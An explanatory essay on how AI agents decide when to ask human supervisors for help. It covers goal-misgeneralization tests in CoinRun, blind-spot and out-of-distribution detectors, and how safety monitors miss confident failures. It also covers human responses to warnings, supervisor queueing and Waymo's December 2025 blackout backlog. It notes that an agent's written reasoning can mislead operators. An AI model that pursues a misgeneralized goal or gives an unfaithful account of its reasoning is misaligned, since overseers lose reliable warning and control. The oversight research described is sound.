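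A developer who cannot train an agent on future conditions can still simulate them. Danesh and colleagues trained a weaker copy of each agent on a small number of its training tasks. They let the copy ask the original agent for help across the full range of training tasks, then chose the rule for asking that worked best. The simulation worked well enough that they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the rules they tried. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions, because the weaker copy should do about as badly.

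Outcome tests can also reveal weaknesses in language-model agents that ordinary benchmarks miss. In Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading coding models scored 75% to 89% when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when they had to detect missing or ambiguous information themselves. The gaps were in the instructions, so the benchmark does not show whether the models would detect a mismatch with their training.

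### The coin experiments

CoinRun, the game with the moving coin, shows how much the baseline matters. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used it to test whether asking for help could correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal. The coin was again at the far right in training and in a random place in the test. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other ending, such as hitting a monster or running out of time, earned nothing.

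A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose the action for that step, and then the first resumed control. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels.

The researchers began with five scores based on the agent's action distribution: its highest probability, its highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action the agent chose, and the entropy. They set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the training levels. With each score, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely. No score was significantly better than the others.

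The timing of the requests was less encouraging. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the real change from training. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended as usual. Its overall uncertainty had not risen much. A threshold that flagged 20% of steps in the training levels flagged very nearly 20% in the test levels, and other percentiles gave the same pattern.

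Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which measures how far an observation lies from familiar ones in a learned feature space. One version used the game image, and the other the agent's internal features from the layer just before its output. The version with internal features clearly outperformed the action scores. The image version was only slightly better than those scores, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels.

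Finally, they let the agent ask at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This did significantly better than the action scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because more of them came early. An agent that asks on a random 5% of steps has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of asking at least once in its first 20 steps, while an agent that asks only when uncertain may make all its requests at the wall. Deep SVDD with internal features also spread its requests through the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Its good results may therefore have little to do with recognising anything unusual.

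### What the agent's features left out

Random asking might have been hard to beat because little improvement was possible. To check, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to choose, at each step, between the agent's action and the supervisor's. A developer could not normally do this, because it requires access to conditions the agent has not yet met. One policy received the game image and the other only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the supervisor playing alone, but they asked the supervisor for help at different times.

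| What the policy received | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given the image used the coin as its cue to ask for help. The policy given the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so asking there let the supervisor guide the jump to the right landing place, and an agent could learn this rule without any concept of a coin.

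Detecting the coin would have helped both policies, but only the one with the image detected it. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Running right always led to the coin in training, so the network did not need to record the coin's position. If they are right, no score computed from those features, including the action probabilities, could respond to the coin, as with the coffee robot's vase.

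The explanation fits the results well, but the evidence is indirect. A policy can ignore available information if a simpler cue earns enough reward. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the agent's features would test the explanation more directly. The experiments also cover only one game and one training algorithm, PPO. The researchers expect a good rule for asking will have to suit the algorithm that trained the agent.

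### Handing over for the rest of the level

In a follow-up, Czempin and colleagues (2026) changed the setup so that the supervisor, once asked for help, keeps control until the end of the level, as might be appropriate in high-stakes work. According to Plaut, who worked on both studies, the two best rules were simple: the agent asked for help either when its highest action probability fell below a threshold or with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than handing the supervisor a random share of levels from the start, and no rule achieved more than moderate success.

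An agent that asks for help with a fixed probability at each step ignores its observations, but it is more likely to have asked the longer a level lasts. At 0.5% per step, an agent that finds the coin within 50 steps has a 22% chance of asking before it finishes, while one still going after 500 steps has a 92% chance of having asked. Long levels are often those where something has gone wrong, so the supervisor takes over more of the levels where help is needed. Handing over levels at the start doesn't have this advantage, because their length isn't yet known.

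The new arrangement may also explain why the highest action probability did well here after doing worse than random asking in 2024. A request made at the wall comes late, but the supervisor can now go back for the coin instead of advising on a single step.

Both explanations depend on the wrong goal being harmless. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the wall loses only time. Plaut warns that rules based on elapsed time may fail when the wrong goal does damage, and he suggests testing them in a version of the game where reaching it kills the agent. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps to reach a deadly wall. If it had a 0.5% chance of asking for help at each step, it would ask in time in only 39% of levels. Raising that to 95% would require a chance of about 3% per step, and the agent would then hand over about a third of the way through a level on average, leaving the supervisor to play most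 of it.

### Blind spots

The coin was visible in the game image, but sometimes an agent's observations leave out the difference that matters. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, it meets an ambulance and confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. A longer version of the work, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), explains that this agent cannot tell an ambulance from a big white car.

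They call an observation a blind spot if it can arise from at least one real situation in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. Write o for the function that turns a real situation into what the agent observes. In the example,

o(ambulance) = o(white car)

If an ambulance and a white car produce the same observation, any out-of-distribution (OOD) score computed from that observation must be the same for both. The ambulance cannot trigger a warning unless white cars do too. The agent also has no reason to be uncertain, because it may have driven past thousands of white cars correctly in the simulator, and more training there would only make it more confident.

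Somebody who can see the difference therefore has to point it out. In the 2018 study, the agent learned about its blind spots as follows:

1. A supervisor either corrects the agent while it acts or demonstrates the task.
2. The agent labels each observation according to whether its own action there was acceptable.
3. An algorithm combines the conflicting labels for each observation and estimates how reliable they are.
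4. A classifier uses the results to predict which other observations are likely to be blind spots.
5. In operation, the agent asks for help at those observations.

One reliable "unacceptable" label is enough to identify a blind spot, but even a hundred "acceptable" labels do not show that an observation is safe, because the next white vehicle may be an ambulance. Demonstrations are also ambiguous because an action that differs from the supervisor's can still be acceptable. The fourth step assumes that blind spots tend to occur with features the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

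Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this method on a version of the game FlappyBird, in which a bird flies between pipes. Flying high near certain copper pipes carried a heavy penalty, but the agent could not observe what a pipe was made of. These are the results with a lenient supervisor, who objected only to the worse mistakes:

| Source of the agent's rule for asking | Average reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
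|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, every difference counted as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, acceptable differences removed | −373 | 5% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

A straight line between never asking and always asking would give about −270 at an asking rate of 14%. Random asking at single steps need not follow that line, but the margin suggests that corrections helped the agent choose when to ask. With the reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the start, so the demonstrations contained no dangerous situations. The review then cleared the agent's early differences as harmless, and the agent flew high into situations for which it had no labels.

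The supervisor in these experiments was a program with a complete view of the game, so the results do not show how well people would label blind spots. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues made both the demonstrator and the agent's simulator training imperfect, and the method did equally well and occasionally better. A more serious limit is that the classifier can learn a blind spot only after somebody encounters it, or one that looks similar to the agent. Even then, asking can waste the supervisor's time. If one big white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, an agent that asks about all of them makes 199 needless requests for each useful one. A sensor that could distinguish the vehicles would be better than any rule for asking.

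### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that failures like those with the coin and the ambulance follow from how most detectors work. A detector is meant to identify inputs that come from a different source than the training data, but most detectors measure something else. Scores computed from a network's features measure how unusual those features are, while scores computed from its logits measure how unsure the network is about which familiar label to choose.

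In one example, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and then received pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A person could easily tell them apart, so the network's features must have failed to capture information that was in the pictures.

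To measure how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues divided the error of the Mahalanobis distance (1 minus its AUROC) into parts. They used several collections of unfamiliar images and four networks trained on ImageNet.

- The error from *indistinguishable features* is what remains when a simple linear classifier learns from both familiar and unfamiliar examples. It represents information that the features do not contain.
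- The error from *irrelevant features* is the improvement in the Mahalanobis distance when it uses only the features that best separate those particular unfamiliar images.
- The rest has other causes.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, or 0.86 with the best features, while the linear classifier reaches 0.92. Of the Mahalanobis distance's total error of 0.25, 0.08 then comes from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant features and 0.06 from other causes.

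In the experiments, choosing the best features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But a developer cannot choose them in advance, because the best features for detecting one collection of images made detection worse on others. Detection improved only slowly as networks and their training data grew. Even a very large network trained on internet-scale data had more than 5 points of error from indistinguishable features when the unfamiliar images resembled ImageNet. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

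Scores computed from logits flagged familiar images and missed unfamiliar ones. The networks had low confidence on familiar photographs that contained several objects, and the AUROC for separating these from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6. Their confidence on unfamiliar pictures of striped textures was at least as high as on ordinary photographs. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

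The paper also challenges the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the right quantity to measure. With unlimited training data, only one model would still fit, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew. Kendall and Gal's depth experiment showed a milder version of this effect, since extra training data also lowered epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar scenes. More data can therefore improve an agent's ordinary work while making it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

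Density models do not solve the problem either. They can fail even when they are exactly right, and Li and colleagues show that a wrong model can do better. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve with mean 2. A density model with the correct mean of 0 treats 2 and −2 as equally unusual, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly placed the mean far below zero would rank larger inputs as less familiar and reach 0.92, the best possible here. The errors that help depend on where the unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data does not contain that information.

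Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps most when later unfamiliar inputs resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, training a network to be unsure about outliers improved detection of most new categories but cut its accuracy on familiar categories in changed conditions by more than 10%. An agent trained this way might better judge when to ask for help, but it might also need help more often.

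### Warning of errors instead of origins

A supervisor could argue that they need warnings of errors, regardless of where an input came from. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) take the similar view that safety monitors should not intervene when conditions change slightly and the agent can still do its task.

This reply answers part of the criticism. A warning could be useful even for a familiar photograph if it contains several objects, because the network may well choose the wrong one. Some missed detections are also harmless. In one of Li and colleagues' language experiments, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another treated more than 95% of examples from a second dataset as familiar. Both datasets use the same task, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly.

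The reply does not help with the dogs. A network that knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog, so every dog is an error as well as an unfamiliar input. An agent that runs past the coin or drives past the ambulance is also making an error on an unfamiliar input. Counting errors tests a detector more fairly, but it does not make confident errors easier to detect.

### Warnings in time to prevent accidents

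Haider and colleagues went further and tested whether warnings would come early enough to prevent accidents. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. They then introduced five changes, such as making the box heavier or having it slide across the table, and recorded 100 episodes with each. They counted it as an accident if the robot dropped the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

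The study compared three detectors. One measured the distance from the current state to the nearest familiar states, another used the errors of a network that predicts several steps ahead, and the third, PEDM, compared predicted and actual next states. All three looked good at separating steps in the changed environments from ordinary ones, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90.

For the safety test, the researchers set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on familiar data. To find out how early a warning had to come, they replayed each episode that had an accident and stopped the robot's motors one step before it, then two, and so on until the accident no longer happened. The last safe moment came 10 to 20 steps before the accident on average, depending on the change. Some accidents happened no matter how early the robot stopped.

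The table gives the results for PEDM, the best of the three. A timely alarm is one that came by the last safe moment.

| Change | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable accidents | AUROC | Accidents with a timely alarm | Accident-free episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
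| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

PEDM had the same AUROC for the sphere and the moving box, but it gave timely warning of 81% of the accidents with the sphere and 29% of those with the moving box. Much of that difference came from the fallback action. The percentages match a count of all accidents, including those that stopping could not prevent, so no detector could have exceeded 40% for the moving box. For the heavier box, the limitation was the detector, because every accident was preventable. The change in weight becomes apparent only once the robot starts to handle the box.

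Averaged over the five changes, the detectors gave timely warning of 52% to 65% of accidents, but they also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of accident-free episodes. The alarms in accident-free episodes correctly reported unfamiliar conditions but were false warnings of danger, and each would have stopped a robot that was not going to drop anything.

Over all five changes, PEDM gave timely warning of about 62% of the accidents, but it also raised an alarm in about 75% of the accident-free episodes. Stopping a random 75% of episodes at the first step would prevent about 57% of all accidents, assuming that a robot that never starts moving avoids every preventable accident. PEDM was therefore only slightly better than chance at picking which episodes to stop in the changed environments. Its advantage should be larger over a robot's whole working life, because a random rule would also stop 75% of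 ordinary episodes.

These figures do not show that detection made the robot safer, because Haider and colleagues compared alarm times with replay results and did not run a detector and a fallback action together. They conclude that OOD detection can contribute to safety, but that it is overly sensitive and cannot determine whether an unfamiliar situation is dangerous.

### Evidence for a safety case

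A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Haider and colleagues explain that a developer who relies on OOD detection must justify confidence in three things: the description of the unknown situations that could occur, the evidence that the detector can find them, and the inference that the detector and fallback action together will reduce failures. The experiments on random asking and timing suggest what evidence each claim would need.

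| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer understands what could change | A specified operational design domain, and an analysis of whether changes would appear in single observations, in the effects of actions or only over several steps |
| The detector responds to those changes | Separate results for each kind of change, with a threshold fixed in advance, and a comparison with random asking at the same rate |
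| Warnings come early enough | The time between each alarm and the last moment at which the fallback action still works |
| The complete system fails less often | Trials of the agent, detector, fallback action and supervisor together, including the number of needless interruptions |

The number of test episodes also matters. If a system has no accidents in n independent test episodes, a tester can be 95% confident that its true accident rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one accident in 1,000 episodes would therefore take about 3,000 episodes without an accident. Haider and colleagues recorded 100 episodes for each change, which even with no accidents would support a limit of only about 3%. The limit applies only to the mix of conditions tested, so testing many bigger boxes would reveal little about heavier ones.

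No test will include every dangerous change. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown situation becomes a known one as soon as a tester defines it. A developer can reduce this problem by having a separate team choose some of the changes and keep them secret from the detector's builders. But that team can only choose changes it can imagine, and it may leave out the equivalent of an ambulance. Haider and colleagues therefore treat assurance before release as partial and want developers to keep updating the safety case with data from operation. Failures the alarm missed are especially valuable for this, but the developer has to find them some other way.

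## Getting a useful response from the supervisor

A timely warning prevents nothing if the supervisor ignores it, misunderstands it or is busy with another agent. The robot-arm tests by Haider and colleagues did not cover the supervisor's response, because the fallback action in their replays needed no person. Much of what researchers know about how supervisors respond to warnings comes from older experiments on automation, especially in driving.

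### Whether people do better when they know a system is unsure

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, put people in a simulator of a highly automated car and gave them other tasks to do while it drove. Only some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Everyone drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version.

When the automation failed, the drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it), which gave them more time to brake or steer. They also appeared to be more aware of the situation and to understand better that the automation could fail. They rated the automation as more trustworthy than the other drivers did, which should reassure developers who fear that showing uncertainty will put users off.

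A system can also display its reliability continuously instead of alerting the supervisor only when it needs help. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto thesis, compared a continuous reliability display with a takeover request, a single alert 6 seconds before a car's automation failed. Only some of the failures were predictable from cues outside the car. Drivers took over better with either display than with none. In predictable failures, they also appeared to take over sooner and more skilfully with the continuous display than with the takeover request. This may be because a falling reliability reading prompts drivers to look up before a failure is certain enough to trigger an alert.

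With both displays, the takeover request always came on time because the experimenter knew in advance when each failure would happen, which a real detector would not. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres in six seconds. In the robot-arm tests, the best detector warned of only about 62% of accidents in time, so the benefit in operation would probably be smaller than in the simulator.

### Which number to show

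A supervisor also needs to know how seriously to take a warning. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested three ways of expressing this with 60 participants. Each person used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while looking for a person hidden in four photographs from simulated drones. An imperfect detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a threat. Participants could see only one task at a time, and each trial lasted 10 seconds, so they lost points on the tracking task if they checked the photographs after every alert.

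| Information given | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overall likelihood | How often the detector is right, whether it raises an alert or stays silent |
| Predictive values | How often an alert means a real threat, and how often silence means there is none |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | How often the detector reacts to a real threat, and how often it stays silent when there is none |

People who received the overall likelihood or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than people who received the hit and correct rejection rates. Du and colleagues had expected this, because a hit rate is not a direct measure of how likely an alert is to be real. In their example, an airport scanner correctly classifies 95% of bags with threats and 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are real. Few people can do that calculation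 in their heads, let alone in 10 seconds.

Developers tend to judge a detector by its detection rate, which is the same as the hit rate, and its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. They should not show these numbers to the detector's users. A statement such as "8 of the last 50 warnings like this one were real" would be more useful to a supervisor.

However, a warning's predictive value depends on the base rate, which a distribution shift can change. A value calculated last month could therefore lead a supervisor to dismiss warnings even though more of them are now correct. Showing the date and number of the warnings used to calculate it would at least let the supervisor judge whether it still applies.

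Telling people the odds does not always help. Du and colleagues cite a study by Fletcher and colleagues in which participants looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target, but did not seem to help participants tell targets from noise.

People in these experiments learned how reliable or certain a system was, not whether an input was unfamiliar. Someone who knows that a system is right 85% of the time can use that figure to decide how often to check it, but the figure may no longer apply when an input is unfamiliar. The results above do not show whether people understand that difference and act on it.

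### When the alarm stays silent

People are better at noticing an unnecessary alarm than a missing one. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they noticed fewer failures when their workload was high.

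Supervisors overlook misses more often than false alarms, likely because only a false alarm gives them something to check. Suppose they overlook 20% of false alarms and about 50% of misses. If a detector misses 40 of 100 unfamiliar situations, the supervisors will catch roughly 20 of them, and nobody will notice the other 20. Detectors also tend to miss failures in which the agent is confident, as it was when it ran past the coin, so a human supervisor is a weak safeguard against them.

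Eye tracking in the same experiment showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays, although one was wrong six times as often as another. They also detected failures about equally well on all three. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several automated displays tend to trust them as a single system. A supervisor of several agents may likewise watch the least reliable one no more closely than the others unless the interface directs attention to it.

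To find failures that the alarm missed, a developer can have supervisors check a random sample of the runs in which it did not go off. If 1% of these runs contain a failure, checking 100 of them gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, provided the supervisor recognises it. The checks also let the developer estimate how often a run without a warning is free of failures, which supervisors need to know to judge how far to trust the absence of a warning.

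### What a warning should contain

An OOD score alone gives the supervisor no way to tell harmless novelty from danger. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose adding a second layer of monitoring for this reason. It works as follows:

1. A separate OOD detector monitors each source of data, such as a camera, a microphone or a pressure sensor.
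2. When a detector flags an input, a second component reports how the agent is processing it, for example by showing the agent's written reasoning.
3. A human operator reads both reports and either lets the agent continue, interrupts it or starts a fallback action.

One example is an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A detector flags a pressure pattern that was absent from the agent's training data. The agent's reasoning shows that it recognised the pattern as a possible sign of a leak and has already taken a cautious step. The operator can then accept that the input is new and let the agent carry on.

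The second layer could mislead an operator, as Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge. A language model's written reasoning may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The problem may be worse here, because an agent that has misunderstood an unfamiliar input could also explain it wrongly. Many tools for inspecting a model also suit the experts who built them better than the people who have to use them. An operator should therefore see the raw reading next to the agent's account of it.

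Flehmig and colleagues limit their proposal to work in which people have time to think, and they have not yet tested it in experiments. They also recommend that operators interact with the agent during normal operation, since people who use a system only in emergencies may grow insensitive to its alerts.

This work as a whole suggests that a warning should answer four questions. The table shows what a delivery robot might send when it reaches an unfamiliar kind of roadworks.

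| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What is unfamiliar? | Front camera: metal plates cover the pavement ahead. Photograph attached. |
| How sure is the estimate? | In the past month, 10 of 40 warnings of this kind required a new route. |
| What will the agent do next? | The robot will wait beside the wall, clear of the crossing. |
| By when is an answer needed? | Within 5 minutes. After that, the robot will turn back. |

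The first answer requires a detector that can identify the source of the unfamiliarity. Separate detectors for each sensor do this roughly, but a single score for the whole scene does not. The second answer describes how often such warnings mattered, so it follows from the results of Du and colleagues.

A busy supervisor can use the last two answers to decide which warning to read first. A developer can estimate the deadline by replaying past failures, as Haider and colleagues did with the robot arm. The warning must also state what happens if nobody replies, because an agent that treats silence as permission will act unsupervised when the supervisor is too busy to reply.

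A warning can also include a question. A short list of options, like the one KnowNo gave its user, takes less effort to answer than an open request for help, as long as it leaves room for "none of these".

### What the agent does while it waits

In the theorem on abstaining, doing nothing always has a reward of zero. Real fallback actions can have much worse results. Stopping a robot arm is usually safe above an empty table, but unsafe when the arm is holding a hot pan over somebody's hand. A language-model agent that halts halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other.

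Driverless vehicles have the same problem in traffic. Aurora (2026), a company that operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck should remain safe even if no remote assistant answers its request, because it would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. That is a better fallback than stopping in a lane, but the truck must keep driving competently for a while in the situation that prompted the request.

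In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that some stops should not count as safe fallbacks. The main standard for classifying automated vehicles uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip, and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. He suggests that a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3 (vehicles that rely on a person as a backup) instead of level 4 (vehicles that can reach safety on their own).

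The harm done while waiting belongs in the rule for deciding when to ask. If an agent waits w minutes for an answer and each minute costs d, it should ask when

p × H > c + d × w

With the earlier values of 0.02 for p, 100 for H and 1 for c, the left side is 2. If each minute of waiting adds 0.25 to the right side, asking is worthwhile as long as the answer comes within 4 minutes. With a 30-minute wait, the right side is 8.5, so the agent would do better to act on its own judgement or find a less harmful place to wait. An agent can apply this rule only if it knows how long the queue is.

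The supervisor's answer can also be wrong. Aurora's trucks follow a remote assistant's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that its vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. These checks protect against a careless or malicious assistant, but they require a vehicle that has just reported an unfamiliar scene to judge whether the advice about that scene is safe. According to Smith, a vehicle might find none of the assistant's suggestions acceptable and remain stuck.

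### How many agents one person can supervise

Companies save money when one person can supervise many agents. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, announced in December 2026 that one operator could oversee more than 20 of its delivery robots in Seoul, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

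These figures come from a company statement and don't show what caused the fall. The robots may be getting into trouble less often, or the new system may be detecting less of it. Operators who no longer watch continuously would miss whatever the system failed to report. Lim (2026) reports in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* that the company plans to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul next year. Robots may ask more questions in lifts and corridors than on pavements, so the ratio of 20 robots to one operator may not work there.

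The average workload is low. If the robots drive 7,000 km a month on their own and this is 99.2% of the total, they cover about 56 km with human help. At a walking pace of 4 km/h, that would take 14 hours out of about 420 hours of operation. Interventions may take longer than the driving, but an operator would still have plenty of spare time on a normal day.

Much of that spare time is necessary, because delays grow sharply as a supervisor gets busier. Suppose one person answers requests that arrive at random from a large fleet, and the time each answer takes also varies at random around an average of s. If the person is busy for a share ρ of the time, a standard result for such queues is

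average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If answers take 1 minute on average, agents wait 1 minute for a supervisor who is busy half the time, 9 minutes for one who is busy 90% of the time, and 19 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. A company that cuts staff until everyone is always busy would therefore have very slow responses even on an ordinary day.

Outsiders can seldom check how close a company is to that point. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles (*Advice, not control*, Waymo, 2026). This ratio means little unless we also know how often the vehicles ask for help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked seven companies for that figure and none disclosed it.

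### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also occasionally send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the slow responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

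The trouble grew over several hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had handled the early stages with few problems. By the evening they were encountering more dark traffic signals and sending more requests for help, until the requests overloaded the remote assistants and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Complaints peaked afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m., because the company still had to get its cars off the streets.

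*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, describes the effects and includes some of Waymo's own figures.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stops of more than two minutes | 1,593 |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on | 96% |
| Reported incidents with driverless cars, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday |
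| Calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |

Dispatchers spent most of their time on the phone waiting, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the street at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in. A third blocked a fire engine heading to a different fire. One city transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Crews had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

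The number of stops does not measure how many questions went unanswered. Waymo told the regulator in a filing that, without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether a car needed the assistance it received in order to proceed. SFMTA also cautions that the city's records do not cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than usual that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

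Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights, so a dark light was not an unfamiliar input in the usual sense. But the company had not prepared for so many cars to meet dark lights at the same time. The rule for requesting confirmation had worked in smaller outages, but it failed when the cars sent more requests than the people answering them could handle. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

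Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety, made a similar diagnosis in Fortune. He blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

### When one cause makes many agents ask

Planning for an average number of requests works if agents run into problems independently, but in a blackout their problems share a cause. As an invented example, suppose 600 cars have ten remote assistants and each answer takes a minute, so the assistants can give ten answers a minute.

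| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| How often a moving car asks | Every 2 hours | Every 30 minutes |
| Requests per minute with all cars moving | 5 | 20 |
| Cars waiting once the queue settles | Almost none | About 300 |
| Typical wait | Almost none | About 30 minutes |

The company has too few assistants for the blackout, though it might reasonably conclude from the ordinary evening that it has more than it needs. On the ordinary evening, the assistants are busy half the time, and only about 4% of requests have to wait. In the blackout, requests at first arrive twice as fast as the assistants can answer them, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute. It stops growing only when half the fleet, 300 cars, is standing still, because waiting cars do not send new requests and the other 300 send ten a minute, which the assistants can just handle.

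Five more assistants would cut the wait to about 10 minutes and the number of waiting cars to 150, but the company would have to find those people within minutes of the lights going out. Sending one answer to the whole fleet would be much more effective. If that message made three quarters of the requests unnecessary, the moving cars would again send five a minute, and the original ten assistants could clear the queue.

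Waymo chose this kind of remedy. Jain told the hearing that the company can now inform its cars of a regional outage, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also said it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and introduced a form of triage for operational problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city how many vehicles it has for each remote operator, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

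Triage matters because delay does more harm for some requests than for others. In the example, a car that blocks an ambulance and joins the back of a queue of 300 would wait half an hour if the assistants worked in order of arrival. The right order can also depend on where the cars are. Smith observed that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately would not find that order.

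A surge in requests, like a rise in the rate of warnings, shows that conditions have changed. In the example, the assistants would receive about 50 requests in ten minutes on an ordinary evening and more than 150 in the first ten minutes of the blackout. A simple counter could therefore alert a manager long before the queue peaked. The manager could then send a message to the fleet or suspend new trips, as Koopman thought Waymo should have done.

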